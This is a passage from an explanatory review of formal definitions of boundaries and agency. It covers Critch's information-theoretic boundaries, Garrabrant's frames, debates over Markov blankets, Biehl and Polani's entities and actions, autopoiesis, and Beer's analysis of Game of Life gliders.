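To make property (d) precise, Critch defines a *decision rule* $r$ as any function that takes the present $(V,A,P)$ and gives probabilities for the next $(V,A)$. The rule may be as simple as a reflex or as elaborate as Bayesian planning, but it does not take $E$ as an input. A *description error* measures how far the rule is from what the system does. One of the two measures Critch suggests is the average KL divergence, a measure of distance between probability distributions that also appears in Friston's free energy. The error is zero only when the rule matches the system exactly. Since the rule does not depend on $E$, an exact match means that $E$ has no direct effect on the next $(V,A)$, so infiltration must be zero too.

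In the example, the best rule is to copy $P$ with probability 0.95. When $E$ agrees with $P$, the true probability is 1, and the error is 0.074 bits. When they disagree, the true probability is 0.9, and the error is 0.030 bits. The average error is 0.05 bits, the same as the infiltration. With this measure, the smallest error that any rule can achieve at a given step always equals the infiltration at that step. The leak is the part of the system's behaviour that no decision rule can account for. Critch stresses that a small error means the rule predicts the system well, not that the system has good judgement. A system that reliably makes poor choices can have a very accurate rule.

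A rule fits over a period if its error stays small throughout, which can depend on whether the system maintains its boundary. Suppose the boundary in the example wears out, so that the probability of copying $E$ doubles at every step unless the system repairs the damage. If the system makes repairs, the smallest possible error stays at 0.05 bits. If it doesn't, the error rises to 0.11, 0.24 and then 0.61 bits, by which point the system hardly has a decision rule. Whether a rule describes the system tomorrow therefore depends on what the system does today under that rule. Critch compares this to a fixed point, a value that a function returns unchanged, because the rule has to produce decisions that keep the same rule in force.

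The environment has a counterpart, the *situation rule*, which takes the present $(A,P,E)$ and gives probabilities for the next $(P,E)$. It describes how the surroundings respond to the system's actions without reference to the viscera, and it can be exact only if exfiltration is zero. The rule keeps fitting only if the environment does not undermine it. Critch calls such an environment sufficiently hospitable, and suggests this as a definition of a living system having a niche. An organism survives only if neither its own behaviour nor its environment's damages either rule too much.

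The two halves of this account are symmetric. Swapping $V$ with $E$ and $A$ with $P$ also swaps infiltration with exfiltration and the decision rule with the situation rule. So Critch's formulas separate the inward channel from the outward one but do not determine which side is the organism. In a comment on the post, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, praised the attention to direction but thought it too early to build a difference between agent and environment into the theory.

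Garrabrant also doubted that every boundary divides neatly into an active part and a passive part. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to the side that controls it more, using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant was still not convinced that these are natural categories, since both sides may control a feature, or neither may. For example, the pressure on a fingertip resting on a table depends on both the hand and the table.

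Critch acknowledges that his picture of living systems is very similar to Friston's, but he built his own account from scratch because he could not tell from Friston's writings what counts as a decision or an action. He gives three reasons for rejecting the assumption that living systems minimise free energy. First, he thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough rather than optimise. Second, he objects that a theory of energy minimisation overlooks how organisms bargain with each other to save energy and spend it on other goals. This objection is less convincing, because free energy in Friston's sense is a bound on surprise, not a supply of fuel. Third, and most important for the boundary, he thinks organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers rather than because they minimise surprise.

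### Crossing a boundary and violating it

Living systems sometimes open their boundaries on purpose. Critch's example is a pair of paramecia, single-celled organisms, called Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open up and exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. If Alex instead pierced Bailey's membrane and forced the same DNA in, that would violate the boundary, because Bailey's rule would have played no part.

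*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's post, drops this distinction and defines a violation as infiltration across a human's blanket. This makes violations easier to measure, but it counts surgery the patient has asked for as a violation, just as it does a stabbing. Critch's version fits our judgements better, but to identify a violation we need to know the decision rule and whether the crossing went through it, as well as the mutual information. Even the paramecia example is not entirely clear-cut, because new DNA may change how Bailey behaves later, so the rule that allowed the exchange may differ slightly from the one Bailey follows afterwards.

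Critch wanted the definition to help with eight problems in AI safety. Four are how to confine an AI system, make it accept correction, stop it from optimising more than necessary and limit its side effects. The other four concern trained models that become optimisers themselves, human preferences that change over time, what would have happened if an AI system had chosen differently, and the conflict between pursuing outcomes single-mindedly and accepting correction or confinement.

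### Dividing space or factoring possibilities

Critch's four variables do not have to be places. Garrabrant explains this by distinguishing boundaries from frames in *Boundaries vs frames* (2022), written partly in response to a draft of Critch's post. He uses *boundary* for a division of the world's objects into those inside and those outside, and *frame* for a division of the world's possible states into two independent factors. Every boundary gives a frame, but not every frame comes from a boundary.

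Two cells that can each be live or dead have four joint states. The only way to divide the cells is to put one on each side, which factors the states into "left cell live or dead" and "right cell live or dead". We could also factor them into "the cells match or differ" and "right cell live or dead", because these two features can also vary independently and together fix the complete state. But whether the cells match is not a feature located in either cell.

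Garrabrant prefers frames because he thinks that starting from a list of objects assumes half the problem is already solved, since someone has picked out the small objects and only the large ones remain to be found. He also wants to cover things such as genes, memes and algorithms, which have no obvious location in space. For example, it is hard to draw a line around the atoms that make up an algorithm running on two computers at once. In a comment, Critch said that he too wanted to cover such cases, including social boundaries, and would rather use the word "boundary" for both. In Garrabrant's terms, Critch's definition is about frames.

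Garrabrant also gives the boundary thickness by treating it as the overlap between agent and environment. In a world of three bits, for example, the agent could cover the first two and the environment the last two. Each has four states, which would make 16 pairs, but they must agree on the shared middle bit, so only eight pairs are possible. Once we fix the middle bit, the other two can vary independently. This is screening-off again, but it concerns which states are possible, not how probable they are. Garrabrant connects the two directions of screening with privacy, which keeps information in, and free will, which keeps outside control out. His earlier formalism of *Cartesian frames* factors the world in a similar way.

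The drawback of this greater freedom is that there are far more frames than boundaries to choose from. There are only three ways to divide three cells so that one is on one side and two are on the other, but 840 ways to factor their eight joint states into a feature with two values and a feature with four.

### A perfect score for an empty patch

Low leakage and a good fit are easier to achieve than Critch's wording suggests. For example, the two-cell-thick ring around any patch of the Game of Life screens it off. If the patch is $V$, the ring's inner layer $A$, its outer layer $P$ and the rest of the grid $E$, infiltration and exfiltration are both exactly zero. Even if the patch is empty, the game's own rule, applied to the patch and the inner layer, is a decision rule that fits perfectly forever.

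An empty patch therefore passes Critch's formal test, although it should fail property (d) as he words it, since nothing the patch does helps to perpetuate anything. His formulas measure only whether the rule continues to fit, not whether the system is the reason. To measure that, we would have to compare what happens with what would have happened if the system had acted differently. If someone rewired a bacterium's motors so that it swam away from food, it would starve, its membrane would fail and its decision rule would stop fitting. No change to the cells in the patch could stop the game's rule from fitting. A rock raises the same difficulty, because a rule such as "stay as you are" may describe it well for centuries.

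### Which histories count

Both measures also depend on a probability distribution over histories of the world. Critch derives it from the world's transition rule and a starting distribution, so only the starting distribution is left to choose. That choice can determine the result. If a deterministic world starts in one definite state, nothing in it is uncertain, so all mutual information is zero and every factorisation has a perfect boundary.

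The leaky example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that $E$ happens to equal $P$ in all the histories we consider. The mechanism is unchanged, and the viscera still copy $E$ one time in ten. But the measured infiltration falls from 0.05 bits to zero, because we learn nothing new from $E$ once we know $P$.

For this reason, one critic gave up his plan to train a neural network to search for features with little leakage. He imagined a moving pattern in Lenia, a smooth relative of the Game of Life. If the histories contain only the pattern drifting through empty space, many arbitrary ways of dividing the world will leak very little. Adding bullets and other patterns leaves far fewer such divisions, but someone has to decide which dangers to include and how often they occur. The critic concluded that the distribution of histories should come from stable mechanisms in the world,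 such as a gun that fires bullets, and that boundaries should be tested by intervening.

Researchers who study information in complex systems had already drawn a similar distinction. Infiltration is a form of *transfer entropy*, which measures how much one process helps predict a second process beyond what the second's own past does. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, argue that measuring a causal effect requires disturbing the source. They use a different quantity, *information flow*, which is calculated from values set from outside instead of observed values. In the example, if we set $E$ by tossing a coin, it no longer always agrees with $P$, and the missing 0.05 bits reappear.

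*A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022) notes that transfer entropy can approximate information flow if it accounts for the right other sources. Critch's formulas account for the system's entire present state, which should help, but in practice nobody observes the whole state of the world. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) gives an example in which an unobserved variable drives two others. Transfer entropy suggests that the first of the two has a long-lasting effect on the second, but intervening on the first reveals an effect only over much shorter times. A hidden common cause like this could make a sound boundary look leaky.

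### Checking a boundary and finding one

Critch's definition gives a way to check a proposed factorisation but no procedure for finding one. Even checking is hard, because estimates of mutual information get much worse as the number of variables grows. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tests Friston's version of the blanket on simulated chemical spots that copy themselves. It reduces the boundary to the net flow of each of two chemicals across it; the estimator it used could not have handled the full chemical fields. For a fixed description of the boundary, simplifying the inside and the outside can hide a leak but cannot create one. Simplifying the boundary itself can make a leak appear where there is none. In the three-bit weather chain, for example, an observer who failed to record the skin would see a false leak between the weather and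 the core.

Gunnar Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tried to find the boundaries instead of assuming them. He simulated several simple controllers in a shared environment and gave an algorithm their recorded variables without labels. The algorithm groups variables that share a lot of mutual information, then tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer groups. If they pass, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states. Zarncke does not yet claim that the algorithm can find agents in real-world data, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. The algorithm also works with a fixed set of recorded variables, which is a problem for an agent that moves, as Demski had pointed out earlier in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023).

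When Zarncke's controllers shared resources or otherwise interacted, the algorithm quickly merged them into one. Allowing a larger leak might keep them apart, but then the number of agents would depend on a threshold that someone has to choose, and Critch's definition does not supply one. The algorithm also treated several separate solar panels as a single agent because they all responded identically to the sun. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense.

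## Following an agent that moves and changes its matter

Demski's point about agents that move comes from an argument by Sam Eisenstat against using Markov blankets as the boundaries of agents. Suppose each variable in a model is a small region of space at a particular moment. An animal sits in the middle of three cells, smells food on the left or the right, and hops towards it. We want a set of variables that contains the animal and nothing else. At the first moment, this is the middle cell. At the second moment, the animal is in the left cell in some cases and the right cell in others. A set that includes both cells always contains the animal, but it also always contains an empty cell.

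Finding out which way the animal went doesn't help, because whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on the model's probabilities before we learn any values. Once we know every value, no variable gives any further information about another, so any set of variables would count as a blanket. The argument doesn't apply to an animal that sits still, or to one that moves one cell to the right at every step regardless of what happens, because a fixed set of regions can cover its path. But almost everything we might call an agent changes course in response to what it senses. We could also give the model a variable for "the animal at this moment", wherever the animal is. Demski objects that such a model already contains the agent, so we no longer need a blanket to find it.

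John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. Eisenstat's argument treats a blanket as a cut through a graph, made up of the graph's own variables. Wentworth allows any random variable that makes two parts of the world independent. The temperature of the animal's skin could be part of such a variable, since we can compute it from the complete state of the world wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and added a note to his post saying that the argument had made an unnecessary assumption about how blankets relate to a causal model. Critch's boundary is also a function of the state of the world, so it can follow a moving agent in the same way.

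Wentworth then defended part of the original argument, saying that if we don't know where the agent will be, we don't know which variables make up its blanket, so the simplest version of the idea lacks something about the agent's location. Demski disagreed, because we can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. That seems right, but whoever writes the function that computes skin temperature still has to specify what counts as skin, and the independence condition doesn't help with that.

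The wider definition also makes an agent's inputs and outputs harder to identify. Arrows in a causal graph show where influence enters and leaves a blanket, but a computed variable has no arrows of its own, and it is unclear how to intervene on it. For example, we could raise the average temperature of the skin by warming one paw or the whole back, and the two might have different effects. Demski reports that Eisenstat was fairly satisfied with Wentworth's reply but thought it left open how much of this structure one could recover. One commenter suggested adding a coarser causal model whose variables are functions of the detailed state, and requiring that interventions in the two models match. This could restore inputs and outputs, but we would still have to find the right coarse variables.

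### Patterns instead of places

Biehl had already proposed a different kind of entity, the *spatiotemporal pattern*, which consists of some variables together with a particular value for each. "Animal in the middle cell, then animal in the left cell" is one pattern, and "animal in the middle cell, then animal in the right cell" is another. Each contains only the animal and occurs only in the histories where the animal goes that way. There are many more patterns than sets of variables. Six bits have 63 non-empty sets but 728 patterns, because a pattern can fix each bit at 0, fix it at 1 or leave it out.

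An *entity set* is the collection of patterns that a theory counts as entities. A theory could count every pattern, including one made of half a glider and half of some distant object. Philosophers call this unrestricted composition. Most people think a whole glider is more of an entity than such a combination, so the theory needs some way of choosing which patterns to count.

Biehl starts with what a definition must allow. If some agents have a certain feature, a definition of entities must not make that feature impossible, though it need not require it of every entity. He uses this argument to derive three requirements:

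- *Compositionality* means that an entity can have several parts, in space and in time. A glider, for example, consists of several cells and lasts for several ticks.
- *Traversal of degrees of freedom* means that an entity can change which variables it occupies. A glider does this by moving. In one simulation, particles jump into and out of a cell-like cluster, which still seems to be the same cluster afterwards.
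- *Counterfactual variation* means that different histories can contain different entities. A glider may cross a patch of the grid in one history, while in another the patch stays empty.

Counterfactual variation between entities in two histories can be in *extent*, meaning that they occupy different cells, or only in *value*, meaning that they occupy the same cells with different contents. For example, two gliders can cover the same cells, including the dead ones around the edge, and differ only in that two neighbouring cells have swapped values. We cannot inspect alternative histories of real organisms, so Biehl appeals to the symmetry of physical laws. If two identical aquariums contain different fish, either fish could plausibly have been where the other is.

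A set of variables can meet the first two requirements, since it can include different cells at different times. It fails the third, because the set is the same in every history and only its values vary. It therefore cannot follow Eisenstat's hopping animal, whose position depends on what happens. Biehl leaves birth, death, growth and replication for later work, although these may impose further requirements.

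A pattern can cover an entity's whole life, so we don't need a separate step to match the thing that exists now with a thing that existed earlier. This is a version of *perdurantism*, the view that objects have parts in time as well as in space. A person's childhood is then a part of the person, much as an arm is. The opposing view, *endurantism*, holds that objects extend only in space and persist from one moment to the next. On the perdurantist view, a glider now and a glider eight ticks later are the same glider if both are parts of one pattern that counts as an entity. Identity over time therefore becomes part of the problem of choosing the entity set.

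### How well a pattern holds together

Biehl's own way of choosing uses the test that a soap bubble passes, in which every part must make every other part more probable. Arms, for instance, are much more common attached to bodies than on their own. The same holds across time, because a living animal makes it more likely that there will be one nearby a moment later.

To turn this into a number, take a pattern $x$ and a way of dividing it into parts, $\pi$. The *specific local integration* of the pattern for that division is

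$$\mathrm{mi}_\pi(x)=\log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the whole pattern occurs. The denominator multiplies the probabilities of its parts $x_b$, which gives the probability the whole would have if the parts were independent. The *complete local integration* is the lowest score that any division gives:

$$\iota(x)=\min_{\pi}\,\mathrm{mi}_\pi(x)$$

The minimum covers every division into two or more parts, and the pattern counts as an entity if $\iota(x)$ is greater than zero.

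Suppose two fair bits always agree. The pattern in which both are 1 has probability 1/2, and so does each part. The score is $\log_2\bigl(\tfrac12/\tfrac14\bigr)=1$ bit, so the pattern is an entity. If the two bits are independent, the pattern has probability 1/4, which is the product of its parts' probabilities, so the score is 0.

Adding a third, independent bit to the two that agree shows why the minimum matters. The pattern in which all three are 1 has probability 1/4. If we divide it into three single bits, the product is 1/8 and the score is 1 bit. If we divide it into the agreeing pair and the extra bit, the product is 1/4 and the score is 0. The minimum is therefore 0, so the three bits together are not an entity, although the pair still is.

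The score applies to particular values, whereas mutual information is an average over them. The two fair bits from before, which match nine times in ten, share about 0.53 bits of mutual information. The pattern in which both are 1 has probability 0.45 and scores $\log_2(0.45/0.25)\approx0.85$ bits. The pattern in which the first is 1 and the second is 0 has probability 0.05 and scores about −2.32 bits. The same two variables therefore contain an entity in one history and none in another, which is the counterfactual variation that Biehl wanted. The average score over all four combinations, weighted by probability, is the mutual information of 0.53 bits.

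We can also read the score as a saving in description length. The best code gives shorter codewords to more probable events. A pattern is an entity if describing it as a whole takes fewer bits than describing its parts separately, however we divide it.

The test is easy to pass, since any score above zero is enough. Biehl mentions that a monkey's leg might slightly raise the probability of a piece of tree trunk. If so, the leg and the trunk could together count as an entity, though with a much lower score than the monkey. A higher threshold could exclude such cases, but the theory gives no basis for choosing one.

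### Two tiny worlds

Biehl calculated all the entities in two small worlds. In each, two bits run for three moments from a random start. In the first world neither bit ever changes, so there are only four possible histories. Each history contains eight entities, all scoring exactly 1 bit. Each bit has four of them, three that each cover two of its three moments and one that covers all three. No entity includes both bits, as one would hope, since the bits are independent.

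In the second world, the pair of bits stays the same with probability 0.97 and changes to each of the other three combinations with probability 0.01. All 64 histories are now possible. If neither bit changes, the same eight entities appear with slightly lower scores. A single bit keeps its value for one step with probability 0.98, so the pattern in which it is 1 twice in a row has probability 0.49 and scores $\log_2(0.49/0.25)\approx0.971$ bits, the highest score in this world.

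There are also new entities that include both bits. Both bits keep their values for one step with probability 0.97, slightly more than the $0.98\times0.98=0.9604$ we would expect if they changed independently. The two bits over two moments therefore form an entity, with a score of about 0.014 bits. Other entities move from one bit to the other. This shows that the definition allows all three features Biehl required. The only connection between these bits is an occasional disturbance that changes both at once, so the definition requires little to join two things into one.

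Oddly, some entities in both worlds exist at the first and third moments but not at the second. If a bit never changes, its first and last values always agree, so together they score 1 bit without the value in between. Biehl does not know whether such gaps arise only because the worlds are so small.

Entities can also overlap, which makes it hard to say how long one lasts. If a bit stays the same for three moments, the pattern covering the first two is an entity, and so is the pattern covering all three. The measure doesn't identify either one as *the* object. When two gliders collide and one comes out, the survivor might likewise belong to two overlapping entities, one for each of the earlier gliders.

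Biehl suggests keeping only the entities from a single division of each history, possibly the one with the lowest score. This works well in the world of constant bits. Dividing the history into the two bits scores 0, and no finer division scores as low, so there are exactly two entities, each lasting all three moments. But in the noisy world, when neither bit changes, leaving the history undivided scores 0, dividing it into the two bits scores about 0.03, and every other division scores more. The rule therefore makes the whole world one entity. By Biehl's definition, an agent has to be part of something larger, so this entity cannot be an agent.

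The scores also depend on which histories are possible. In a deterministic world with one definite starting state, every pattern that occurs has probability 1, and so does every part of it. All scores are then 0, so the world contains no entities. Every boundary in such a world is perfect by Critch's measures.

Larger worlds are too large to search exhaustively. Biehl proved a theorem that reduces the work of finding the entities in a complete history. We score every way of dividing the history, then discard each division that has a finer version with an equal or lower score. Apart from single variables, the pieces of the remaining divisions are exactly the entities in that history. But six variables already have 203 divisions, and the number grows faster than exponentially. A seven-by-seven grid in the Game of Life over three ticks has 147 variables, which can be divided in so many ways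 that the number has more than a hundred digits. A table of probabilities for arbitrary histories of that size would need $2^{147}$ entries. The rules of the game make most of those histories impossible, which shortens the table but doesn't reduce the number of divisions. Biehl concludes that proofs will be more useful than simulations for studying the measure.

### Action without a choice

Treating entities as complete histories creates a difficulty for action. The animal that hops left is a pattern that includes the hop to the left, so it could not have gone right. Biehl and Polani deal with this by comparing it with other entities. An entity acts at a given moment if another possible history contains an entity that meets three conditions:

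1. At that moment it occupies the same places.
2. At that moment everything around it is the same.
3. At the next moment it differs from the first entity.

The second entity may differ from the first on the inside, or the two may be identical until the next moment. Biehl and Polani call the difference at that next moment an *extent action* if the entities occupy different places, and a *value action* if they occupy the same places with different contents.

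The definition is based on which events people call actions. We don't call a sunrise an action, because we understand and can predict it. People once attributed lightning to Zeus, but stopped as they came to understand it. Biehl suggests that we still see other people as acting partly because their brains are hard to observe and understand. This would make action relative to what an observer knows. The formal definition avoids this by requiring the two entities to have identical surroundings. Any observer in those surroundings is then in the same state in both histories, and so can't predict which continuation will follow. Even an observer who could distinguish the two entities earlier must have lost that information by now.

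Eisenstat's animal has to be a little more complicated to act in this sense. If it always hops towards the smell, it never hops different ways in the same surroundings, so its hop is a response but not an action. But if it hops towards the smell when hungry and away from it when frightened, then with the smell on the left, a hungry animal goes left and a frightened one goes right. Nothing outside the animal distinguishes the two cases beforehand, so both hops are actions. For an ordinary agent with fixed variables, the definition means that the present surroundings do not completely determine the agent's next state, a condition known as *non-heteronomy*.

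To define perception, Biehl and Polani hold the entity's past fixed and vary its surroundings. They take all entities that are identical up to the present and still exist at the next moment, and group them into branches by what they are like at that moment. For each possible state of the surroundings, they calculate the probability of each branch. Two states count as the same perception if they give every branch the same probability. A hungry animal therefore has different perceptions when the smell is on the left and when it is on the right. Rain in the next valley doesn't change what the animal perceives if it doesn't affect where the animal hops. For an agent with fixed variables, this definition reduces to their simpler grouping of environment states for two interacting processes.

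In the noisy world, for example, one entity starts in the bottom bit and continues in the top bit. Biehl compares two ways it could continue, one with the top bit at 0 at the next moment and the other with it at 1. Of these two, the first has a probability of about 99% if the top bit starts at 0 and about 1% if it starts at 1. The entity therefore perceives the top bit's starting value, but in a strange way, by moving into the bit that has it.

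The probabilities also depend on which continuations we compare. Biehl and Polani can define perception uniquely only if entities with the same past cannot separate later within a single history. Biehl compares such a separation to two light beams that shine on the same spot of a wall and then move apart. The entities in his small worlds do overlap in this way. When he replaced one of the two continuations in the example, the probabilities changed slightly, but the perceptions happened to stay the same.

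### A constant bit acts and so does noise

The definition of action is very weak. Biehl finds that both bits act even in the world where neither ever changes. When the bottom bit is 0, the top bit can be 0 in one history and 1 in another. Its surroundings are the same in both, but at the next moment it is still 0 in the first and still 1 in the second, so it acts just by staying as it is. The same is true of the bottom bit. A rock would also act in this way if a rock with a different interior could have been in its place. The definition of perception does better, since under it the constant bits have no perceptions.

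Random events are another problem for the definition. If a particle jumps left or right purely by chance, nothing in its surroundings can predict the jump, so the jump counts as an action. Biehl and Polani think random events should not count as agents' actions. They hope that a good choice of entity set will exclude them, because an event that is independent of everything else should not be part of a larger entity. But Biehl found a counterexample in the noisy world. Two entities are identical at the first moment, in the same surroundings, and then continue in different bits. The difference is due only to noise, but both still qualify as entities and both act.

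Biehl considers four responses and finds none fully satisfactory. We could require an entity's present state to help determine its next state, but if action already requires a link from one moment to the next, it is unclear why we need a separate definition of entities. We could conclude that complete local integration is too weak a criterion, though he would find this surprising, since a pattern has to pass the test for every possible way of dividing it. Perhaps the action is less random than it looks, because the measure depends on the entire history and may connect its parts in unexpected ways. Or we could accept random events as a primitive kind of action and rely on the requirement that agents have goals to exclude them from agency.

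The last response depends on a definition of goals, which Biehl leaves open. He expects a goal to connect an entity's actions with its perceptions, so that what it does suits what it senses. A random jump would then be an action but not part of any goal-directed behaviour. This might exclude too much, because randomness can be useful. An animal that flees in unpredictable directions is harder to catch, and Biehl and Polani mention random number generators as a possible counterexample to the idea that independent events cannot serve a goal.

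## The boundary as the product of the system it encloses

Under Biehl and Polani's definition, a random jump is an action, and so is a rock staying where it is. The definition does not depend on whether what a thing does helps it continue to exist. In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made this self-maintenance the defining feature of life. They held that a living thing continually produces itself, including its own border, and called this kind of organisation *autopoiesis*, from the Greek words for "self" and "production".

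Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, quotes their full definition of an autopoietic system. Such a system is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. The components, through their interactions, keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they make the system a distinct unit in space by marking out where the network operates.

Gaul illustrates this with the bacterium *E. coli*. Each chemical reaction in the cell is a process, and one reaction makes molecules that another uses. Together these reactions, the cell's metabolism, make its DNA, proteins, sugars and lipids, and some of the lipids form its membrane. Without the membrane, the molecules would drift apart and the reactions would stop, including those that make the membrane's lipids.

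On this view, we find the border by tracing which processes depend on one another, not by looking for a surface. If we start from any reaction in the cell and trace what made the things it needs, most paths lead back through enzymes and the membrane to that same reaction. The path to sugar in the surrounding water doesn't lead back, because nothing in the cell makes that sugar. No reaction in the bacterium makes glass either, so a glass jar around the bacterium isn't part of it, even though the jar has a much more obvious surface than the membrane and may keep the bacterium alive.

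This also explains how a system can persist while its parts change. Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's *organisation*, the relations among its parts that make it the kind of thing it is, from its *structure*, the particular parts and relations it has at a given moment. A cell constantly replaces its molecules but survives as long as its organisation does. The answer still depends partly on the observer, because one structure can have many organisations. Gaul compares this to the way the same animal is this dog, a dog and a mammal.

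Gaul lists three disputes about the definition: whether the boundary has to be physical, whether a system can extend beyond it, and whether the network must make every one of its components. Read literally, the original wording also admits trivial networks in which no process really needs any other. Later authors therefore add that an autopoietic system must be *precarious*, meaning that its processes would run down without one another.

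### Work that builds its own channels

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that autopoiesis does not distinguish organisms clearly enough from the many other circular processes in nature. For example, water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back, but nobody thinks the water cycle is alive. They ask which parts of a cell form the closed loop, and how that loop can be closed while energy and matter pass through the cell.

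Part of their answer comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who asked what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf, as a bacterium seems to when it swims towards sugar. His tentative answer was that it must be able to reproduce and to carry out a thermodynamic work cycle. Kauffman borrowed the idea that work is a constrained release of energy. Burning fuel in the open air pushes gas in all directions, but inside a cylinder it drives a piston. Making the cylinder also takes work, which the engine's builder has already done. A cell's enzymes and membrane are constraints too, and the cell uses some of the work they make possible to build more of them.

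Montévil and Mossio define a *constraint* relative to a process and a time scale. When $A$ turns into $B$, $C$ is a constraint on that process if it affects how the change happens but the process leaves the relevant features of $C$ unchanged over that time scale. For example, a sloping board changes how a ball rolls, and the rolling leaves the board as it was. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Over a longer period the enzyme breaks down and the cell has to replace it, so the same molecule is a constraint on a fast process and the product of a slow one.

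The ball does nothing to maintain the board. In an organism, by contrast, the constraints maintain one another, and this is what Montévil and Mossio call *closure of constraints*. A much simplified cell with three constraints shows the idea:

| Constraint | Process it channels | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| membrane | the drift of molecules, which it keeps inside | the enzyme, which helps make new lipids |
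| enzyme | the reaction that makes lipids | the ribosomes, which assemble new enzymes |
| ribosomes | the joining of small molecules into proteins | the membrane, which keeps their building materials together |

If any one of the three fails, the other two eventually fail too. The sugar that fuels the cell is not part of the closure, because the reactions use it up. A test tube holding the cell is not part of it either, because nothing in the cell maintains the test tube, even though it constrains where the cell can go. The cell is therefore open to energy and matter while its constraints form a closed set. The membrane belongs to that set because of what it does and what maintains it, and would belong even if it were not on the outside.

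### From self-production to agency

Autopoiesis alone gives a system only one standard, whether it survives or falls apart. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that this leaves out better and worse ways of being alive, such as illness and fatigue. He added *adaptivity*, a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to its environment when it gets close to the limits of its viability. An adaptive system responds differently to tendencies that lead towards those limits and tendencies that lead away from them, turning the first kind into the second or bringing them closer to it.

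Suppose a cell has 14 units of energy, loses one an hour, and dies if its store falls below 10. If it only keeps making itself, it reaches that limit in four hours. An adaptive cell might start swimming differently when its store begins to fall, reach water with more sugar, and have 16 units after those four hours. Both cells were autopoietic at the start, but only the adaptive one changed its behavior in response to its falling energy.

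Di Paolo helped build this into a definition of agency. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system defines itself as a distinct unit.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: it is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: it regulates this activity in relation to norms.

A bacterium drifting in a current meets the first condition, but the current is the source of its movement. When the bacterium swims by turning its flagella, it is the source, and when it swims in a way that keeps it supplied with sugar, it also regulates the movement by a norm. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps sustain itself as a result. They think even very simple protocells can qualify, and they do not restrict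 agency to living organisms.

Self-production also breaks a symmetry that was a problem for the earlier proposals. In Hutter's model and in Critch's, swapping the agent and the environment leaves the formulas unchanged. A bacterium differs from its pond because the bacterium's own activity maintains it, while most of the pond would exist without that activity.

A more serious difficulty is how a simple organism could regulate itself by a norm. Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025) argue in *Strange (mental) machines* that it would have to evaluate its own state. If it does this through further structural changes that must also be evaluations, the regress never ends. If blind mechanisms are enough, it is unclear why we should call this evaluation. Blind mechanisms do seem enough for drawing a boundary, because a bacterium whose receptors blindly adjust its motors still keeps itself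 alive by swimming. The objection is a bigger problem for the further claim, common among Di Paolo's allies, that adaptivity gives an organism a meaningful point of view. *Strange (mental) machines* also describes a stricter school that stays with the original theory and regards an organism's goals as an illusion of its observers. On that view, we can still use autopoiesis to determine where the organism ends, but not to show that it is an agent.

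### The glider, cell by cell

These ideas are hard to test exactly on a real cell, because nobody can list all its processes. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer instead used the Game of Life, starting with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). He treats the game's rule as the physics of a small universe and a glider as an individual that produces itself within that universe.

Beer counts 22 cells as the glider, made up of five live cells and the 17 dead cells next to them. The dead cells are included because if one of them were live, a neighbouring cell might have the wrong number of live neighbours, and the next glider shape might not appear. They also separate the live cells from everything else, since nothing outside the glider can affect a live cell within one tick. Like a membrane, they therefore act as a border and take part in the processes that keep the glider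 going. A glider has two basic shapes, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. Each can face four ways and has a mirror image, which makes 16 states.

In work published in 2014, Beer tested both glider shapes with every possible arrangement of the cells immediately around them. The 24 cells around the glider's 22 can be live or dead in $2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$ ways. For each arrangement, with the rest of the grid empty, he checked whether a glider was still there after one tick. The wedge survives in 72,440 of these surroundings and the rocket in 22,496, so more than 99.5% are fatal to each shape. Both shapes survive in only 1,148.

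The surroundings that a glider survives fall into six classes, according to how they change its state:

| Shape | Effect of the surroundings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| wedge | the same as empty surroundings | 8,320 |
| wedge | turns it but keeps its direction of travel | 21,112 |
| wedge | reverses its travel (first way) | 8,192 |
| wedge | reverses its travel (second way) | 34,816 |
| rocket | the same as empty surroundings | 15,456 |
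| rocket | reflects its direction of travel | 7,040 |

A system's *cognitive domain*, in Maturana and Varela's terms, is the full set of interactions it can survive. The word "cognitive" overstates what a glider does, but the idea is close to Biehl and Polani's definition of perception. Surroundings in the same class leave a given glider in the same state, so it would respond the same way to whatever it encountered next.

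A glider that survives one tick may not survive for long, because its surroundings also change according to the game's rule. Even surroundings in the same class can develop differently, and in Beer's three examples from one class the glider lasts one tick, three ticks and indefinitely. Of the 72,440 surroundings in which the wedge survives the first tick, it survives a second tick in only 4,458, five ticks in 2,362 and more than ten in 2,241. If two gliders meet on an otherwise empty grid and both survive, neither changes the other's course, because that would take live cells in at least two separate places around a glider, and another glider can reach it in only one.

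### Limits derived from the rules

In most models of survival, the modeller sets the limits, for instance by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen level. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) instead derives a glider's limits from the processes that make it up.

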